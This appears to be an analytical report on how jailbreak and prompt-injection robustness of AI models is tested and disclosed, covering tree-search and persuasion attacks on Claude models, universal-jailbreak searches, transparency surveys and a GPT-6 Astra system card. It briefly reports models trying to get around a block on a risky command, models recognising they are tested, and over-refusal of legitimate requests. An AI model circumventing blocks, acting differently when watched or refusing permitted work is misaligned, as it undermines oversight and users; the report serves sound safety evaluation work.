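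The team began with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybercrime to misinformation. A separate language model, modified not to refuse, acted as the attacker. The team ran two of its four methods against all three Claude models. In the first, tree search, the attacker model tried several versions of a request and developed the most promising ones further, based on the answers. In the second, persuasion, it rewrote the request once to make it sound more acceptable. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

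| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate, both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

In the first row, robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then fell below the Opus 4.8 level. The other rows show that under tree search, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 mainly because it so often returned nothing. When it did answer, the attacks worked about as often as they did on Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, the models differed even among the requests they answered.

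An empty response still stops the attacker, so 2.72% correctly measures how often attacks succeeded. But a safeguard that returns nothing to 44% of attacks may also return nothing to many legitimate users. If Anthropic later relaxed the safeguard to help those users, the attack success rate could rise even if the model itself had not become more vulnerable.

### A new attacker and a new panel of judges

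The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a serious weakness, which the team admits. The team used one attacker model against the first two models and a newer one against Fable 5.1, so some of the rise from 2.72% to 8.19% could reflect a better attacker.

The team doubts that a stronger attacker model explains most of the rise. It argues that a stronger attacker should do better with every method and in every category of harm. But the gap was far larger for persuasion than for tree search, and Fable 5.1 was more robust than Fable 5 in some categories. The two attacker models were also similar in size.

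The second point is fairly persuasive, since a better attacker shouldn't make its target safer. The first is weaker, because an attacker that writes better could easily gain more from persuasion than from tree search. Persuasion depends entirely on one rewrite, while tree search gives a mediocre attacker several chances to recover from a bad first draft. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but the team had not done so. For now, the evidence suggests that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade than Fable 5, but gives little idea of how much easier.

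The ranking also depended on how many of the five judges had to agree. Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate at every threshold. Fable 5.1 had the highest when at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8's rate was slightly higher when one or two votes were enough (10.39% against 9.91% with a single vote).

The judges also changed between June and September. In June the team counted an answer as harmful if two of three judge models agreed, which gave totals across all its methods of 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. One of those judges turned out to accept nearly every answer as harmful. With the new panel of five, the totals fell to 1,315 and 620. A reader comparing the June and September totals for Opus 4.8 might think Anthropic had improved the model, when much of the difference could come from stricter judging.

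The team says its results reflect the model versions and safety settings available when it ran the tests. This caveat is sensible, but readers also need the first and last day of each round, especially for Fable 5, which was offline for part of June.

### Two results for Claude Fable 5

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Another team got hundreds of harmful answers from the model, which does not contradict FAR.AI's finding.

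| | Timm and colleagues | Tests of three Claude models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | Static combinations of known techniques | Mainly tree search and persuasion |
| Harms | Five domains of weapons and cyberattacks | Ten categories, many of them less severe |
| Success | One attack works on at least 75% of a domain's requests | At least four of five judges call one answer harmful |
| Result for Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak | 2.72% of attempts |

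The rule for success makes the biggest difference. If an attack works on 5 of every 100 requests, the second test counts those five successes. FAR.AI's test would almost certainly eliminate the attack at the first stage and count none of them. A model could therefore give thousands of harmful answers to different attacks even if no single attack is a universal jailbreak.

The two tests also agree where they overlap. Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's static attacks. The second team ran a large set of static attacks that disguised the wording of requests, and no more than 0.2% of them succeeded against the model. The team's success rate for cybersecurity requests was also close to zero.

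The teams may also have attacked different safeguards under the same model name. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for all users on 12 June, after the US government placed it under export controls, and restored access on 1 July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the model returned with a new safety filter tuned to block one technique that Amazon researchers had flagged. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after the relaunch. Any results published in June must come from tests run before the suspension.

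Anthropic added a single filter, which targets one technique. The filter probably explains little of the gap between the two results, but readers need the test dates to notice that it was added.

### How long experts need

Success rates are a poor measure once nearly every attack fails. An alternative is the time skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its constitutional classifiers, which are input and output filters trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Outside red-teamers had already spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version for the demonstration. Within about a week, participants had passed every level of the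 challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The two tests involved different versions of the filters, different groups of people and different rules, so the public's success doesn't show that the first test was worthless. The public may have succeeded because the new filters were weaker, more people took part or someone had a better idea.

Anthropic kept revising the filters. Timm and colleagues note that the company deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and attribute the most robust safeguards in their own tests to more than a year of revisions.

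The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long experts take to find universal jailbreaks in models from several developers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's testers found such jailbreaks in every system they examined, but that the search is taking longer for certain models and categories of harm. The government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time rose from "minutes to several hours between model generations", or roughly 40-fold.

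*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the AISI researcher Davies, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from about 10 minutes to about 7 hours over six months. But within a single model, his team needed about 5 hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get past those against other kinds of harm. The 40-fold figure seems to describe areas where developers had made a particular effort, so it should not be generalized to all AI safeguards.

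Chance alone is unlikely to explain AISI's increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours, unless the institute picked the most striking pair from a long list. Suppose that each time came from a single search, and that the testers were equally likely to find a jailbreak in any given minute. If two models are equally robust, the chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). That is about 2% for AISI's 42-fold increase, but about 17% for a fivefold increase. Testers would need to repeat the searches to distinguish smaller increases from chance.

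Expert time is also hard to compare across tests because the experts improve. Davies points out that attacks become more sophisticated as defences get better. If AISI's testers had better methods by the time they tested the second model, the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours understates how much the safeguards improved, because someone using the older methods might have taken even longer or given up.

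### Finding the cause of a change

When a developer releases a new version, it may change the model's weights, its filters and how readily it answers all at once. An outside tester sees only the combined effect. To find which change caused a different result, someone would have to change one thing at a time and keep the attacks, the graders and the rest of the system fixed.

Cisco came close to doing this with Grok 4.1 Fast, which users can run with or without reasoning. In adaptive conversations, attacks succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off. The rate fell by 45 percentage points in the same test with reasoning on. This is much better evidence about a cause than the comparison between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, because only one known setting differed. According to Help Net Security, Cisco's researchers found no model card or public benchmark, among those they reviewed, that reported this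 kind of difference between settings.

Outsiders can rarely isolate the effect of filters, because they can't switch them off. The developer could run the old model with the new filters and the new model with the old filters, using the same attacks in the same week, to see which change affected the result. If the developer doesn't publish such a test, outsiders can show that a product became easier to attack between two dates, but usually not why.

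Repeated tests are also limited to attacks the testers know about. FAR.AI drew most of its techniques from public sources, so its results are weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a group that keeps its methods private. One group can easily miss what another finds. By the time FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 failed to produce a universal jailbreak, researchers at Amazon had flagged a technique that worried the US government enough to hold up the model until Anthropic blocked the technique.

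## Surveys of what model documentation discloses

Outsiders can test a released model, but only the developer can report which attacks it tried before release, and when. Researchers have surveyed model documentation several times to see what developers disclose, but no survey was designed to count the security claims that come with a list of attacks and a test date. The most useful results therefore come from survey items about similar disclosures.

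### Early surveys

The largest survey is Liang and colleagues' *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024). Fewer than half of the models in that survey had a card, as Appel (2025) notes in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*. Developers filled in the sections on training and citation most often, while fewer than 20% of cards had anything under risks, limitations and biases. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one model in ten had a card with anything in that section.

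A completed risk section could contain one sentence on gender bias or a full red-teaming report, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often cards report attacks. In a sample this large, most cards must also describe small or specialised models rather than chatbots like Claude.

Appel looked at security directly, in a literature review that draws on a Google Scholar search for work published since 2019 on machine-learning security and documentation. The review includes no new count of cards. Appel concluded that the documentation standards have no section on security and that practitioners rarely write about it. Lack of awareness may be one reason. In one interview study that Appel cites, almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common types of attack the interviewers mentioned.

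The conclusion about standards is slightly too broad, because FactSheets, which Appel lists among the best-known formats, include questions about adversarial attacks. Appel also covers attacks beyond jailbreaks, such as corrupting a model's training data or stealing the model. But the review helps explain why older cards so rarely contain security claims, since the most widely used template had no place for them. Appel proposes adding one, with an entry for security tests and their results.

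### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Each company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators for its May 2025 flagship model. The flagships included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all now several generations old.

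Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and Wan and colleagues compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the average total by almost 10 points.

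The final mean score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The paper gives two totals for Anthropic (43 and 46) and two for Meta (28 and 31), but only the higher totals are consistent with the reported mean.

The 17-point drop partly reflects changes in how the index was compiled, so it can't all be attributed to growing secrecy. Wan and colleagues had rewritten the index, with 55 new indicators and only 9 unchanged, and they scored some companies for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The lower participation matters because companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others.

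Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 OpenAI earned a point for the GPT-4 system card's account of how it warns, suspends and bans users who misuse the model. Wan and colleagues found much less detail on this in the o3 card. OpenAI has since described its account reviews for Astra.

Five of the indicators bear most directly on security claims. "Mitigations" here means measures that reduce a model's risks, including safeguards.

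| Indicator | Question | Companies that earned the point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mitigations efficacy | Does the developer test its post-training mitigations and disclose their effect? | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| External reproducibility of mitigations evaluation | Are the code and prompts for repeating that test public? | None |
| Risks evaluation | Did the developer test for risks before release and publish the results at release? | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
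| External risk evaluation | Does the developer name the parties it contracted to evaluate risks? | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Change log | Is there a public log of changes to the model? | All 13 |

Eight companies listed their post-training mitigations, but only three published evidence of how well those mitigations work.

The zero for reproducibility is limited evidence of poor disclosure, because a developer must publish its code and prompts to earn that point and may have good reason to keep working jailbreaks private. It could still publish the number of attacks, the success rate and the test dates, but it would get no credit for them under this indicator.

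The perfect score for change logs also doesn't show that developers retested their models after changing them, because a change log need not mention retesting. Customers can learn from a change log that a model has changed, which gives them a reason to ask whether the old test results still apply. At least six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no public protocol for numbering and retiring model versions, so their customers may find it hard to tell which version they are using or whether it is the one the developer tested.

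### Attacks and dates in the index

None of the 100 definitions in the paper requires a list of the attacks tried or the date of a test. Two mention adversarial attacks, but both are about whether the developer discloses its defences. The closest they come to requiring a date is that risk tests must take place before release. A test six months before release would qualify, even if the developer had since retrained the model.

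Little detail may be enough to satisfy the indicator on risk evaluation. For IBM, Wan and colleagues quote scores on a test called ATTAQ, such as 0.87 for deception and 0.86 for violence.

The quoted passage gives seven such scores but omits the test date, the number of attempts and whether any filters were active. It also names the model as Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, whereas the index lists IBM's flagship as Granite 3.3. IBM may have supplied more elsewhere, but these omissions come from the most transparent company in the index's history.

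### Reports of individual evaluations

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) came closer to addressing how long a result stays valid. They chose 20 reports, dated October 2023 to February 2025, on tests of advanced models. These included developers' own documents, such as OpenAI's o1 system card, and reports by outside testers, such as UK AISI.

The survey scored each report on nine components, giving 0 for a missing component, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The scores reflect how thoroughly a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. For example, a report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and justifying this.

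The average score across all components was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers evaluated (1.25), and much lower on the testers' access and resources (0.35), which covers whether the safeguards were on and how much time and computing power the testers had. Without this information, a reader can't tell how hard the testers tried to break the system. Only 7 of the 20 reports gave any of it, and none of those scored above 1.

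None of the 20 reports stated obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which a result stops being valid. Staufer and colleagues give substantial fine-tuning and changes to system components as examples, so these criteria are similar to conditions that would trigger a re-test. The sample wasn't random, and even in a random sample, zero out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 14%, but stating such criteria was clearly not standard practice.

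Test dates came up in interviews with ten experts on AI evaluation. Some described a tension between companies' wish to release quickly and the time an audit needs, during which model versions change. Staufer and colleagues recommend that auditors report how long the audit took, but the nine components include neither the test window nor the list of attacks. The paper refers readers to the literature on each type of evaluation for details of method.

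### Results with and without safeguards

A low rate of harmful answers is easier to interpret if the reader also knows what the model could do without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, March 2025) argued that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards, and found that they rarely did. The team's July 2025 post for FAR.AI, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, reviews seven models and products from six developers.

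| Model or product | What the developer had reported |
| --- | --- |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Results with and without safeguards |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | A "medium" risk rating, with a system card to follow |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | Results for a "low-refusal" version, which Anthropic did not define |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | Results with safeguards only, in limited detail |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | A brief statement that Meta had found no meaningful help to malicious users |
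| Qwen-2.5 (Alibaba) | Basic results with safeguards only |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | No safety evaluation |

The July post covers a small sample case by case, and parts of it soon became outdated. It describes the system card for o3, the model behind Deep Research, as still to come, but Wan and colleagues quote from an o3 card in the index published that December.

Bowen and colleagues also ran a small experiment to show why both results matter. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking chemistry questions to estimate each model's chemistry knowledge. They then turned the questions into dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%,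 but it answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. If the safeguards on o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed, o1 would probably reveal more dangerous knowledge.

The comparison of developers covers results with safeguards and results without them, regardless of which attacks the developers tried or when. Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers report how well their safeguards withstand adversarial attacks, but they did not count how many developers already do.

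### How the choice of items affects the result

Two surveys judged Google's documentation for Gemini 1.5 differently. Staufer and colleagues gave the Gemini 1.5 paper an average score of 1.44, the highest of their 20 reports. Bowen and colleagues criticised the Gemini 1.5 model card for saying little about methods or results. The two teams may have read different documents, but they also asked different questions. A long report that explains its limitations and states its evaluators' expertise can score well with Staufer and colleagues even if it gives no results for the model without safeguards.

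Findings about Anthropic also vary with the date and the question asked. Bowen and colleagues found no results with safeguards for Claude 3 or 3.5, while Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic the point for mitigations efficacy on Claude 4. Anthropic may have started to publish more, or the two teams may have accepted different kinds of evidence. A statement such as "Anthropic discloses how well its safeguards work" therefore needs a model name and a date, as a security claim does.

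### Changes to safety frameworks

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's standing policy on how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers change these policies without telling readers exactly what changed. Zhu excluded system cards and model cards because they report on a single point in time.

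A developer may state in a system card that it tested a model in line with its framework. If the developer then loosens the framework, the same statement in the next card refers to a weaker standard.

Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For eight of the pairs, the developer published some account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to features such as a commitment's scope, threshold or binding force.

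Under a strict standard, which required the account to state which commitment or class of commitments had changed and in what direction, 64% of these changes were silent. Under a lenient standard, which required only that the account mention the class of commitment, 30% were silent. For about a third of the changes, then, the account mentioned the class of commitment, but readers had to find the change themselves.

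Under the strict standard, published accounts of policy changes did not mention 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Anthropic's account of the move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its policy did not mention that the company had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Zhu does not infer an intent to conceal, and the people who write changelogs may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

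The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models coded the changes first, Zhu reviewed part of that coding, and no other human coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty items. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. But most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced, and they lowered the strict rate in that sample only from 58% to 52% or 55%. The finding that many changes go unidentified therefore seems more reliable than the figure of 64%.

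Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with changed text under the same web address or version label, and in two of them the changes were material. Two readers could therefore cite the same version of a framework and mean different texts. Developers could do the same with system cards, so readers who rely on a card have reason to save a dated copy.

Wan and colleagues report that all 13 companies have change logs for their models. Zhu's study of framework revisions suggests a stricter test for these logs, because they could also leave out changes. xAI received the point for its model's change log but published no account of any of the four framework revisions that Zhu examined. A survey of system cards could compare successive versions, as Zhu did with frameworks, and count how many changes to the safeguard tests appear in the log.

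### Whether a disclosed result is true

A survey can show that a developer has published a statement, but not that the statement is accurate. Two scorers who agree that a company disclosed a test are agreeing about what the document says, without having seen the test itself. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that auditors' disclosures would be hard to verify even with a thorough reporting format.

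A survey could miss an error like the one in the launch post for FAR.AI's leaderboard. The post wrongly said that test conditions were identical for all four models, but a coder who checked only whether it described those conditions would have marked them as disclosed. Finding the mistake required reading the technical report, and finding a wrong success rate would usually require a new test of the same version.

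With little extra work, surveys could measure how well system cards date their security claims. For each claim, a coder would record whether the card identifies the attack set, the model snapshot, the safeguard configuration, and the first and last day of testing. These are mostly yes-or-no questions, like those in the Transparency Index. None of the surveys discussed here includes them all, so the share of system cards that properly date their security claims remains unknown.

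## What recent system cards say about attacks and test dates

The GPT-6 Astra system card is long and detailed, so it is a good place to check how much a careful reader can learn about a developer's attacks on its own safeguards. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and later added appendices on three more products. Other developers may disclose more or less.

The table applies the same questions to each of the card's main tests of jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections.

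| Test | Attackers | Adaptive? | Safeguards active | What counted as a successful attack | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static jailbreaks | Attacker programs | No | Refusal training only | Astra gave unsafe help | Astra refused 91.5–98.3%, depending on the category |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Attackers developed from internal red-teaming | Yes | Refusal training only | At least one of *n* attacks got meaningful help with harm | Better than earlier models |
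| Known jailbreaks and variations on them | OpenAI | Partly | Model and safeguards together | For cyber, a "qualifying" exploit on a benchmark | None for cyber |
| Search for new jailbreaks | OpenAI's automated attackers | Yes | Model and safeguards together | Not defined | Some found, then mitigated |
| Outside red-teaming | Four unnamed organisations | Probably | Model and safeguards together | Broad forbidden help without too much loss of ability | None |
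| Harmful biology requests | SecureBio | No | A "safeguarded configuration" | Astra gave a substantive answer | 17.1% of requests |
| Prompt injections | Gray Swan | No | A "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The card's text doesn't give a start or end date for any of these tests. The only test-related dates it gives are those of Gray Swan's attacks, which come from January through April 2026.

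OpenAI describes the chapter on safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which it keeps private partly because the details could help attackers. That report may contain some of the missing details, and could well contain every date. Most gaps in the card are therefore better described as "not stated" than as "not tested", which outsiders don't have the evidence to claim.

### What counted as a successful attack

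For cyberattacks, OpenAI relied heavily on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It tested whether previously reported jailbreaks, and variations on established ones, would get Astra to produce a working exploit. None of the previously reported jailbreaks led to a "qualifying" exploit, a term the card does not define.

Astra's abilities make this result more informative than a refusal rate alone. In a separate capability test, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, though OpenAI suspects that it saw some of the old vulnerabilities in training. A lack of skill therefore probably doesn't explain why the jailbreaks failed. But ExploitBench covers only one kind of harm, so a jailbreak that got Astra to write convincing phishing emails wouldn't register on it.

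OpenAI used a two-part standard to judge jailbreaks from the four private organisations. It first assessed how much help forbidden by its policies a jailbreak unlocked. If there was a gain, it then assessed how much the jailbreak reduced Astra's abilities, because a jailbroken model that answers badly is less useful to an attacker. The organisations found no jailbreak that met the standard. The card gives no threshold for either part, so they may have found no jailbreaks at all, or several that were too narrow to count.

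SecureBio's result looks much worse than OpenAI's, although SecureBio sent harmful requests rather than elaborate attacks. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's static test, Astra refused more than 97% of the biological jailbreaks with its filters off. Filters should make a system refuse more, so the gap probably comes from the requests or the grading. For example, some requests have both peaceful and harmful uses, and SecureBio may want models to refuse some of these that OpenAI allows.

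SecureBio also measured how often the models answered harmless requests. Astra answered 95.3% of them, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the improvement in refusing harmful requests came with more mistaken refusals.

### What the static test measures

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the static test's high-risk biology prompts, and Astra refused 97.3%. The 5.8% figure alone is a poor measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's protection, because OpenAI's prompts targeted earlier GPT models and its production filters were off. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the released product.

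Astra's own 97.3% refusal rate is less likely to result from how OpenAI chose the prompts, because the held-out attacker program wrote half of them. The figure would be more useful if OpenAI gave separate rates for the two halves, because a model that refused every prompt from the familiar attacker and 94.6% from the unfamiliar one would also average 97.3%.

OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate but not the number of prompts. The widths of the intervals suggest between 300 and 450 prompts per category, which is enough to show that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set.

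### The order of the tests

The most important omission in the Astra card is whether the outside tests came before or after OpenAI's mitigations. OpenAI added these mitigations after its own search found new jailbreaks. The four outside organisations also attacked the system and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria.

If the outside testers attacked a version that already had the mitigations, their failure is some evidence that the mitigations work. If they attacked an earlier version, they may have missed jailbreaks that OpenAI's own search could find, because they had less access than OpenAI's red team, though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. Their result would then be much weaker evidence about the product that customers can use.

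Knowing when the outside tests ended and when OpenAI switched on the mitigations would largely settle whether the tests were run with the mitigations in place. OpenAI says it is still testing the mitigations against new attacks, but the card gives no success rate for attacks on the version with them.

OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming took 200,000 chip-hours, counting only the computing that Astra needed and not that of the attacker programs. This was clearly a large search, but 1,000 chips could do that much work in just over eight days, while 100 chips would need almost three months. Readers therefore can't tell from the total when the testing began and ended, or how many attacks OpenAI tried.

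OpenAI does give the duration of another kind of test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spent three days testing whether Astra would deceive people or sabotage work, and for two of those days it had fast access to a version with visible reasoning. Apollo cited the short window as one reason not to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence. Readers can't take testing time into account in the same way for the jailbreak results, because OpenAI doesn't say how long the four organisations had.

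### Which version the testers attacked

The card has no snapshot identifier for any of the attacks. Gray Swan attacked a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). SecureBio worked with pre-release versions, and Apollo with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version". These may all have been close to the released model, but a reader can't tell how close.

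The safeguard configurations are also hard to determine. SecureBio had access to two safeguarded configurations of Astra, but the card reports a refusal rate for only one and doesn't identify which. OpenAI describes what the filters do in some detail but gives no version numbers or thresholds.

How long the model reasons before it answers may also affect the results. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it measures safety at the product's lowest reasoning setting because that setting reflects most use. The text of the Astra card doesn't give the setting for the jailbreak tests. If more reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak, as it generally seems to, a test at the highest setting would make Astra look more robust than many customers would find it.

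A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this recognition in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo saw such signs in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one of the higher reasoning settings. The card reports no such measurement for the jailbreak tests. A chatbot that suspects a test might refuse a prompt it would answer for a customer, which would inflate the refusal rates. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would be worth checking.

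### Dated attacks and counted attempts

The card documents prompt injections more fully than jailbreaks or any other attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its IPI Arena, and OpenAI dates the attacks to the first quarter and April of 2026. For each scenario, Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The average across scenarios was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

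A reader therefore knows who supplied the attacks, how many there were, roughly how old they were and how many attempts the figure covers. Gray Swan must have run the full set between April and early September, a range of about five months. That is still much narrower than any range a reader can work out for the jailbreak tests.

In OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injections, Astra resisted attacks in 99.79% of queries, so attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would give about a 3% chance of at least one success. The number of attempts therefore explains part of the difference between 0.21% and 8.5%, and the rest probably comes from the attacks themselves or the way each team set up its test.

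OpenAI gives even more detail for dots, a set of always-on agents powered by Astra that read a user's email and act on it. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI sent an agent 500 simulated emails, 166 of which contained attacks written by GPT-Red, its automated attacker. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded.

If every attack was an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.02% on the success rate. If attacks within a run tended to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count 100 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of runs with a success. OpenAI published both counts, so readers can use either assumption. In an adaptive version of the test, GPT-Red kept revising one email in each of 100 chains in response to what the agent did, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

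Human testers did find weaknesses in dots, in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI changed its policies, retested selected scenarios and launched the product with some "known vulnerabilities" that it considers difficult to exploit. People may be better attackers than GPT-Red, or OpenAI may have run GPT-Red only after fixing the worst problems. Here too, the dates of the two tests would help distinguish between these explanations.

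### Attacks involving chemical weapons

The card contains no separate result for attempts to get help with chemical weapons, although OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology and chemistry together and its filters cover both. The static jailbreak test covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI describes the known-jailbreak tests and the search for new jailbreaks as tests of "cyber and biological safeguards".

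OpenAI says it prioritizes biological capability tests because biological threats could be more severe. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how effective the chemical safeguards are, and they may work differently from the biological ones. When FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's safeguards blocked very few plain chemical requests before the model could answer.

OpenAI may have tested chemical jailbreaks without publishing the results. The four outside organisations could have tried some, and the prompts on violence might include a few. One sentence in the card would clarify whether anyone tested them.

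Parts of the card are much clearer about which tests are missing. UK AISI could not complete its tests of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour when Astra acts as an agent, and OpenAI reports both this gap and the resulting uncertainty. OpenAI is less specific about universal jailbreaks, saying it is "likely that some such jailbreaks will exist" for any model of this type and that it aims to make them hard to find.

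### Results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol (a cheaper alternative to Astra) and GPT-6 Luna (its fastest and cheapest model). It ran the static jailbreak test on both, again without production safeguards.

| Share of jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
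| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The new tests were necessary because models with similar names and training were not equally robust. In the severe biology category, attacks got past GPT-6 Sol about ten times as often as they got past Astra (18.7% against 1.8%). Luna did better than GPT-6 Sol on cyber prompts, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too many requests, including legitimate ones.

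The figures for the older models seem to come from an earlier round of testing. The cyber rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol match those in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and a second run would probably have produced slightly different numbers. Reusing them is reasonable if neither the models nor the prompts changed. But the table doesn't mark which columns are new, so a reader could easily assume that all the results are from September.

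OpenAI handled its alignment tests better. In a dated note, it explains that it updated several of them and ran the new versions on Astra as well as the newer models. In one test, a second model blocks a risky command and the tester records whether the first model tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported rate is 5% of runs in the main text and 7.3% in the appendix. Without the note, a reader might think one of the figures was a mistake or that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse.

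### Safeguards carried over from an earlier model

OpenAI implemented "the same set of safeguards" for GPT-6 Sol and Luna as it describes in the GPT-5.6 system card, because it places them in the same capability categories as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. The GPT-5.6 card describes those safeguards as tailored to each model's capabilities.

The software may differ between models that have the same set of safeguards. One of the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol tracks patterns in the model's internal activity, and OpenAI trains and tunes such filters separately for each model because the patterns differ. If GPT-6 Sol also has this filter, its version must be new, so attacks on the old one would be only indirect evidence of how well the new one works.

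The appendix reports no search for new jailbreaks in GPT-6 Sol or Luna, and no attacks on them by outside organisations. Both may have happened without OpenAI reporting them. But the same document also covers Astra, so a company that wants to use Luna could read that four organisations found no qualifying jailbreak and assume they had tested Luna.

OpenAI checked whether existing safeguards still worked in dots, a new product. It ran Astra as a dot and in Codex, its coding product, and compared how often the safeguards blocked certain requests. They blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in both products. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, so it is hard to know how precise the comparison is. If there were 40 in each product, for example, the 2.5-point gap would be a single request.

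Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog post on the system card for the later GPT-6.2 models, quotes OpenAI as saying that it changed when the models refuse high-risk requests after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. According to thezvi, the change only partly made up for the regressions. To interpret any jailbreak rate for these models, a reader needs to know whether the test took place before or after the change.

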